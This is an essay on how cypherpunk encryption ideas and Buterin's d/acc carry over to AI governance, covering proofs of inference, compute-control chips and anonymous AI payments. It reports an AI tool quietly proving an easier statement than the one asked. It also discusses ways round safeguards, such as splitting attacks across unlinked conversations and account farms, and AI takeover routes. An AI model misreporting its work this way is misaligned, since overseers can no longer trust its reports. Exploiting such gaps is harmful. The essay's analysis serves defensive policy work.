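Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, circulated *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* in 1988. It predicted that people would soon trade and talk over computer networks without knowing one another's names, and that governments would find it harder to tax and regulate them. May listed zero-knowledge proofs among the methods that would make this possible.

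In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (1993), Eric Hughes argued that people couldn't expect governments or companies to grant them privacy out of kindness, so they would have to build it themselves. *How to be cypherpunk* (Benet, 2025) credits the movement's pioneers with building PGP, a program for encrypting email, and with fighting the "crypto wars" over government attempts to restrict encryption.

Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, stated the core of the argument in 2012: "It is easier to encrypt information than it is to decrypt it." A laptop can encrypt a gigabyte with a 128-bit key in about a second. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years, on average, to find the right one. Adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. The protection works against a state as well as a thief, and no authority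 has to approve or enforce it.

However, encryption protects only the message. Narula (2025) gives the example of a private chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that leaks because someone takes a screenshot or adds a reporter by accident. Encryption can also weaken over time as attacks improve. Users can switch to newer encryption, but this doesn't protect messages that someone has already recorded.

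The cypherpunk movement's politics fit AI governance awkwardly. *The History and Philosophy of Cypherpunk* (Hampshire, Halpin and Ben Guirat, 2024) describes the movement's goal as abolishing the state, a goal AI regulators are unlikely to share.

### From encryption to d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, extended the argument from encryption to technology in general. In November 2023 he proposed d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and he developed the idea 14 months later in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). "Differential" means speeding up defensive technologies more than those that help attackers. "Decentralized" means that the defence shouldn't depend on good people being in charge.

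Buterin sees the two aims as connected because free societies do best where defence is easy, while people elsewhere tend to end up under whoever is strongest. Encryption is a model case of technology that makes defence easier, but d/acc also covers vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for spotting false claims. Zero-knowledge proofs fit in because they let people share useful facts, such as readings from a home virus detector, without giving up their privacy.

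AI safety researchers raised the objection that Buterin found most compelling. They argued that superintelligent AI might arrive within about six years, too soon for defences to be ready, so the world also had to slow dangerous work down. In response, he proposed legal liability for harm that AI causes and, in case liability was too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

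Under this second proposal, every industrial AI chip would come with a small trusted chip that lets it keep running only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies couldn't keep one country's chips running while stopping another's.

In 2026 Buterin turned to what individuals can do. According to the news site HODL FM, he wrote in February that the cypherpunk ideal of verifying everything had never been workable because people would not do all that checking. In his *d/acc* essay, he had already imagined personal AI assistants that check proofs for their owners. In May, in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), he discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that provide safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

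### Can defenders keep the advantage against AI hackers?

The cypherpunk argument rests on the assumption that software does what its designers intended. AI models that can automatically find flaws in software threaten that assumption. Some security experts now think defenders will have to spend more on AI than attackers do, which would favour whoever has the most money.

Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, disagrees. He considers the danger serious but temporary, because AI can also help remove flaws. An AI system can write a program and a mathematical proof that the program has certain properties, and ordinary software can check the proof. A person then has to read only the statement that the AI proved. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is also optimistic, because it believes that software has a limited number of defects and that defenders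 can now hope to find them all.

Formal verification works best when the goal is much simpler than the program. For a zero-knowledge proof system, the goal fits into one sentence: if the verifier accepts, then either the program produced that output or someone has broken the hash function. The Lean proofs for FlashProve follow this approach.

Buterin also describes how formal verification can fail. In November 2025, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda found that libcrux, a partly verified cryptographic library, produced different keys from the same input on different types of machine. The proofs hadn't covered the faulty part of the code. In another case, Buterin asked one of his AI tools to prove a statement, and it substituted an easier one.

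In AI governance, formal verification can strengthen checking tools such as proof verifiers and the software inside enclaves. It can do much less for a language model, because good behaviour has no exact specification. Engineers can still verify a small program that limits what the model may do. Buterin's assistant, for example, can read his messages, but a separate program lets it write to other people only after he confirms.

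### Who pays for a proof

An encrypted message stays secret unless someone attacks it, but outsiders can't verify claims about an AI model until someone produces a proof, which suits a dishonest developer. Proving an answer also takes an honest provider far more computation than producing it, and a dishonest provider can avoid that work by refusing to provide a proof.

Checking a model's identity, however, can be cheap. With FlashProve, one H100 can produce proofs for 459 randomly chosen answers in about 70 minutes, for a few dollars. That is enough to almost certainly expose a provider that falsifies 1% of its answers. The same proofs can convince any number of customers and regulators.

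Proving has also become much faster, going from about an hour for a small model in 2024 to seconds of GPU time per request for a large one with FlashProve. Proving a complete large training run still takes far too much computation, but computation is no longer a good reason to refuse a sample of proofs about inference. The provider still has to adapt its software and want to be audited.

A law could require AI providers to prove that they are running the approved model. A large customer, such as a bank, could also insist on such proofs in its contract. Customers would have a reason to insist if they were liable for their AI systems' mistakes.

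In *d/acc*, Buterin prefers to make users liable, because they decide how to use a model. Some users couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for the companies that build and host models, and for owners of equipment that an AI system hacks and uses to cause harm. He accepts that none of this liability would restrain a military.

### Pressure on developers that stay silent

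Honest developers might volunteer proofs to distinguish themselves. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 how voluntary disclosure can force others to disclose too.

Suppose four developers would score 90, 70, 50 and 30 on a safety test that customers trust. If none of them proves its score, customers assume each would score the average, 60. The developer with 90 therefore gains by proving its score. The other three now average 50, so the developer with 70 gains by doing the same. That leaves an average of 40, so the developer with 50 does the same. Customers can then infer that the remaining developer would score lowest.

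The cost of proving determines how far this goes. If a proof costs the equivalent of 15 points of reputation, the top two developers still prove, because they gain 30 and 20 points by doing so. The developer with 50 would gain only 10, so it stays silent, as does the worst one. Cheaper proofs would therefore expose more of the weak developers.

The pressure also works only if customers care about the score, and a company that uses a model to write advertisements loses nothing when the same model helps a stranger build a weapon. AI companies' record on disclosure isn't encouraging either. They scored poorly in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, although many of the missing facts would have cost almost nothing to publish.

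### Whom people must still trust

Two people who encrypt their messages don't have to trust the companies that carry them. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof lets people verify one exact statement without trusting the developer. But someone still has to write the safety test, sign the laboratory results or inspect the network taps. Users of an enclave also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever guards the machine.

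This is still progress, because a dishonest developer would have to corrupt other people instead of just lying. Rivals can also divide the trust between them, as in the audit room where American and Chinese computers would have to produce the same result. The cypherpunks wanted a system that needed no trusted authorities, but AI governance can at best have several that check one another.

Buterin's weekly signatures illustrate the difference. Because all three bodies must sign, any one of them could stop the world's industrial AI chips, and none could exempt a favoured user. This removes much of the signers' discretion, but a signer that was hacked, bribed or mistaken could switch off hospitals' AI systems along with everyone else's. Inspectors would also have to check that owners hadn't disabled the trusted chip.

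*d/acc* presents both liability and the chips as stopgaps, because Buterin thinks whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

### Who gains from each use

Encryption usually shields a person from an institution. Most proposals in AI governance let one institution inspect another.

| Use | Who pays | Who gains | Whose power it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
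| Encrypted messages | The people talking, very little | The same people | Governments and network companies |
| Proof of which model answered | The provider | Customers, and honest providers | Dishonest providers |
| Certified safety test | The developer | Users and the public | The developer |
| Proof of training compute | The developer | Regulators, and rivals that keep to the limit | The developer |
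| Checks under a treaty | The inspected state | The other states | The inspected state |
| Private inference in an enclave | The provider or the customer, a few percent | The customer | The provider |
| Weights that open only on approved hardware | The developer and the customer | The developer | The customer |
| Anonymous paid requests | The user and the provider | The user | The provider |

Inspection by institutions can still serve d/acc's aims. Leading AI developers are powerful companies, and a check on them can protect people who cannot inspect those companies themselves. A regulator that verifies a compute limit without receiving the model's weights also gains less power than one that demands a copy.

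Requiring developers to provide proofs could nevertheless strengthen the largest companies. The computing cost of proving a sample is about the same for small and large services, and each developer needs specialists to adapt a proof system to its model. A company with ten million daily requests could easily afford these expenses, but they might keep a small competitor out of the market.

Governments could misuse the tools as well. If a provider can compute statistics on private conversations without revealing any of them, officials may ask for statistics they could never have justified collecting openly. Narula, who works on some of these technologies, argues that their developers talk too little about such dystopian outcomes and that the technology probably needs thoughtful policy alongside it.

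### When a proof fails or never arrives

Encryption keeps a message unreadable even if nobody notices the attack, but a failed proof only shows that something is wrong, and someone then has to act on it. A customer can change providers, a regulator can impose a fine, and a state can leave a treaty. The proof protects nobody if none of them has a realistic alternative or the power to punish.

A missing proof is informative only if someone expected one. Nobody expects one from a criminal who runs a downloaded model on rented chips, or from a state about a secret data centre that inspectors haven't found. Proofs restrain only those who take part, so they lack encryption's ability to protect people from attackers who follow no rules.

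Some designs act without waiting for a person to respond. The Weight Custody Manifest withholds a model's decryption key from hardware that fails its check, and Buterin's chips would stop if the signatures did not arrive. A blockchain can take a cheater's deposit automatically. These designs are closer to encryption in this respect, but each works only as well as the hardware or rule it depends on.

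### If no provider can read the conversation

The cypherpunks knew that criminals would use their tools. May conceded in his manifesto that people would trade stolen material and national secrets under the same protection as everyone else. In *Trust Everything*, Crapis accepts a similar risk for defensive technology today, which is that a new cryptographic protocol could also help attackers coordinate undetected.

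AI makes the conflict sharper because an AI provider's computers may write the malicious code, whereas a telephone company only carries a criminal's call. The provider can refuse the request or close the account only if the conversation shows that the user is an attacker.

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin (2026) describes running a 35-billion-parameter model on his laptop because he is alarmed that people are giving AI companies the details of their whole lives. The model generates about 90 tokens a second, and no provider can monitor it. But it couldn't complete a difficult programming task, so he had to send the problem to Claude.

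For such cases he suggests several layers of protection. A local model first removes private details from the question. A mixnet, a network that shuffles many people's messages, hides where the question came from, and an enclave hides the question's contents from the provider. Homomorphic encryption could eventually replace the enclave, but for now anyone who could afford to run a model with it could afford to run the same model at home.

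Payment is the remaining link to the user's identity, because a credit card or an account connects every request to one person.

### How anonymous payment would work

In February 2026, Crapis and Buterin, in *ZK API Usage Credits*, proposed a way to pay for AI requests without revealing who sent them or which requests came from the same person. It works as follows:

1. The user picks a secret number and deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds funds and pays them out under fixed rules. The contract adds a hash of the secret number to a public Merkle tree of depositors.
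2. Each request uses one numbered ticket, starting at 0, and has a maximum price.
3. The user sends the request with a zero-knowledge proof that she is one of the depositors and has enough credit for this ticket. The proof doesn't reveal which depositor she is.
4. The provider answers, calculates the actual price and returns a signed refund for the difference. She can count the refund as credit in later proofs.

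The user has enough credit for ticket number *i* if

*(i + 1) × maximum price ≤ deposit + refunds so far*

With a deposit of $100 and a maximum price of $0.50, she can send 200 requests before she needs any refunds. If each request actually costs $0.20, she gets back $0.30 every time, and her deposit lasts for 498 requests. The deposit also limits how fast she can send requests, because she can't have more than 200 waiting for refunds at once.

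To stop her from using a ticket twice, the scheme uses straight lines, as Shamir's secret sharing does, with one line for each ticket. Every line's height at position 0 is her secret number, but the slope is different for each ticket. The text of her request determines a position on the ticket's line, and she has to send the line's height at that position.

Suppose her secret number is 7 and the slope is 3. A request at position 2 gives a height of 13, which reveals nothing about the secret by itself, since lines with many different starting heights pass through that point. If she reuses the ticket for another request at position 5, the height is 22. Anyone with both points can work out that the slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2) = 3 and the secret is 13 − 2 × 3 = 7, and can then claim her deposit. Sending the same request again gives the same point, so she can resend it after a lost connection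 without losing her deposit.

The user also deposits a second sum, the policy stake. If she asks for something the provider forbids, such as instructions for building a weapon, the provider can have the contract destroy this stake. The provider can't keep the money, so it has no financial reason to invent violations. Every forfeiture is recorded publicly, so outsiders can see whether a provider destroys stakes unusually often, but they can't judge a particular case unless the provider publishes enough of the request.

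Crapis and Buterin don't explain how the contract would find the right stake while the user stays anonymous. The contract might require users to prove, when they withdraw their money, that none of their tickets is on the public record of violations.

### What the penalties can and cannot reach

The scheme punishes a reused ticket with mathematical certainty. Everything else depends on what the provider can see in a single request.

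| Abuse | Can the scheme punish it? |
|---|---|
| Using one ticket for two requests | Yes, automatically |
| Flooding the service with requests | It limits the number, and the sender pays for each one |
| Asking openly for weapon instructions | Yes, if the provider reads the request and recognises the violation |
| Splitting an attack into separate, harmless-looking conversations | No, because the provider can't connect them |
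| Collecting thousands of answers to train a copy of the model | No, for the same reason |
| Using a permitted answer to cause harm later | No, because nobody can trace it to a user |
| Sending a forbidden request to a model in an enclave | Only if software inside the enclave checks requests |
| Running a model on one's own computer | No |

A request usually includes the whole conversation so far, so a provider could still notice an attack that develops within one conversation. But the scheme hides whether two conversations came from the same person. In a reply to the proposal, one reader describes a user who asks about a local restaurant in one conversation and about how to overthrow the Iranian government in a later one. Hiding that link could save a dissident's life, but it would equally protect someone who asked about a hospital's software and about a flaw in that software in separate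 conversations.

The penalty is also a weak deterrent against a serious attacker. A gang that expects $100,000 from an extortion scheme would risk a $100 stake many times. A stake large enough to stop the gang would exclude most ordinary users. Innocent users could also lose their stakes by mistake. If the provider's filter wrongly flagged one innocent request in 10,000, a user who sent 500 requests would have about a 5% chance of losing the stake. Users might have to give up their anonymity to appeal.

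### How anonymous the users would be

Readers of the proposal also found ways users could lose their anonymity. The provider sees how long each answer is and how quickly its computers produce it, and a former engineer at the AI company Hugging Face argued that the provider could use these patterns to link requests to one another. The engineer suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes, which would waste an estimated 20–40% of what users pay.

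The same engineer found that one version let the provider track a user's encrypted balance across requests, and Crapis changed the design. Someone later replied to *ZK API Usage Credits* that the deposit is public, so observers may be able to trace it to a person through a cryptocurrency exchange. The user's writing style can also identify her.

These weaknesses wouldn't help a provider much against professional attackers, who could take more care than ordinary users. But today's identity checks don't reliably stop such people either. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes how account farms, platforms that supply phone numbers and brokers who create fake credentials help people get around AI providers' sign-up checks. With anonymous payment, providers would therefore lose less information about skilled attackers than about careless ones, who now use accounts in their own names.

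### Who decides what counts as abuse

Buterin suggests that the provider and user could agree in advance on another AI model to judge whether a request broke the rules, and that a smart contract could enforce its decision. This would give the provider less power over its users. But if the judging model were public, attackers could test their requests on a private copy until one passed, and if it were secret, users couldn't know which rules they had accepted.

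In *No Mods, No Masters*, Sobel and Grimmelmann call the hope of replacing human moderators with fixed digital rules a mirage. They are writing about online communities, but screening requests to an AI model raises a similar difficulty. A request to explain how a virus spreads may come from a nurse or a terrorist, and someone has to decide which answers are too dangerous, update the model that judges them, and hear appeals.

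Anonymous credentials, which Hampshire and colleagues count among the missing parts of the cypherpunk legacy, could help with requests whose danger depends on who is asking. A university could sign a credential for each of its virologists, who could then prove they held one without giving their names. An AI provider could answer advanced questions about viruses only for credential holders and leave ordinary requests open to everyone. The university would have to be careful about whom it approved and be able to cancel stolen credentials.

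Buterin's broader answer is to protect the targets, so that less depends on catching every attacker in conversation. *d/acc* proposes a defence against each route by which AI might take over the world: secure computers to counter hacking, protection from disease to counter engineered plagues, and better tools for judging information to counter manipulation. Progress will probably be uneven, because a software company can send a fix to millions of computers within a day, while a vaccine against a new virus takes weeks even in Buterin's optimistic picture of 2042.
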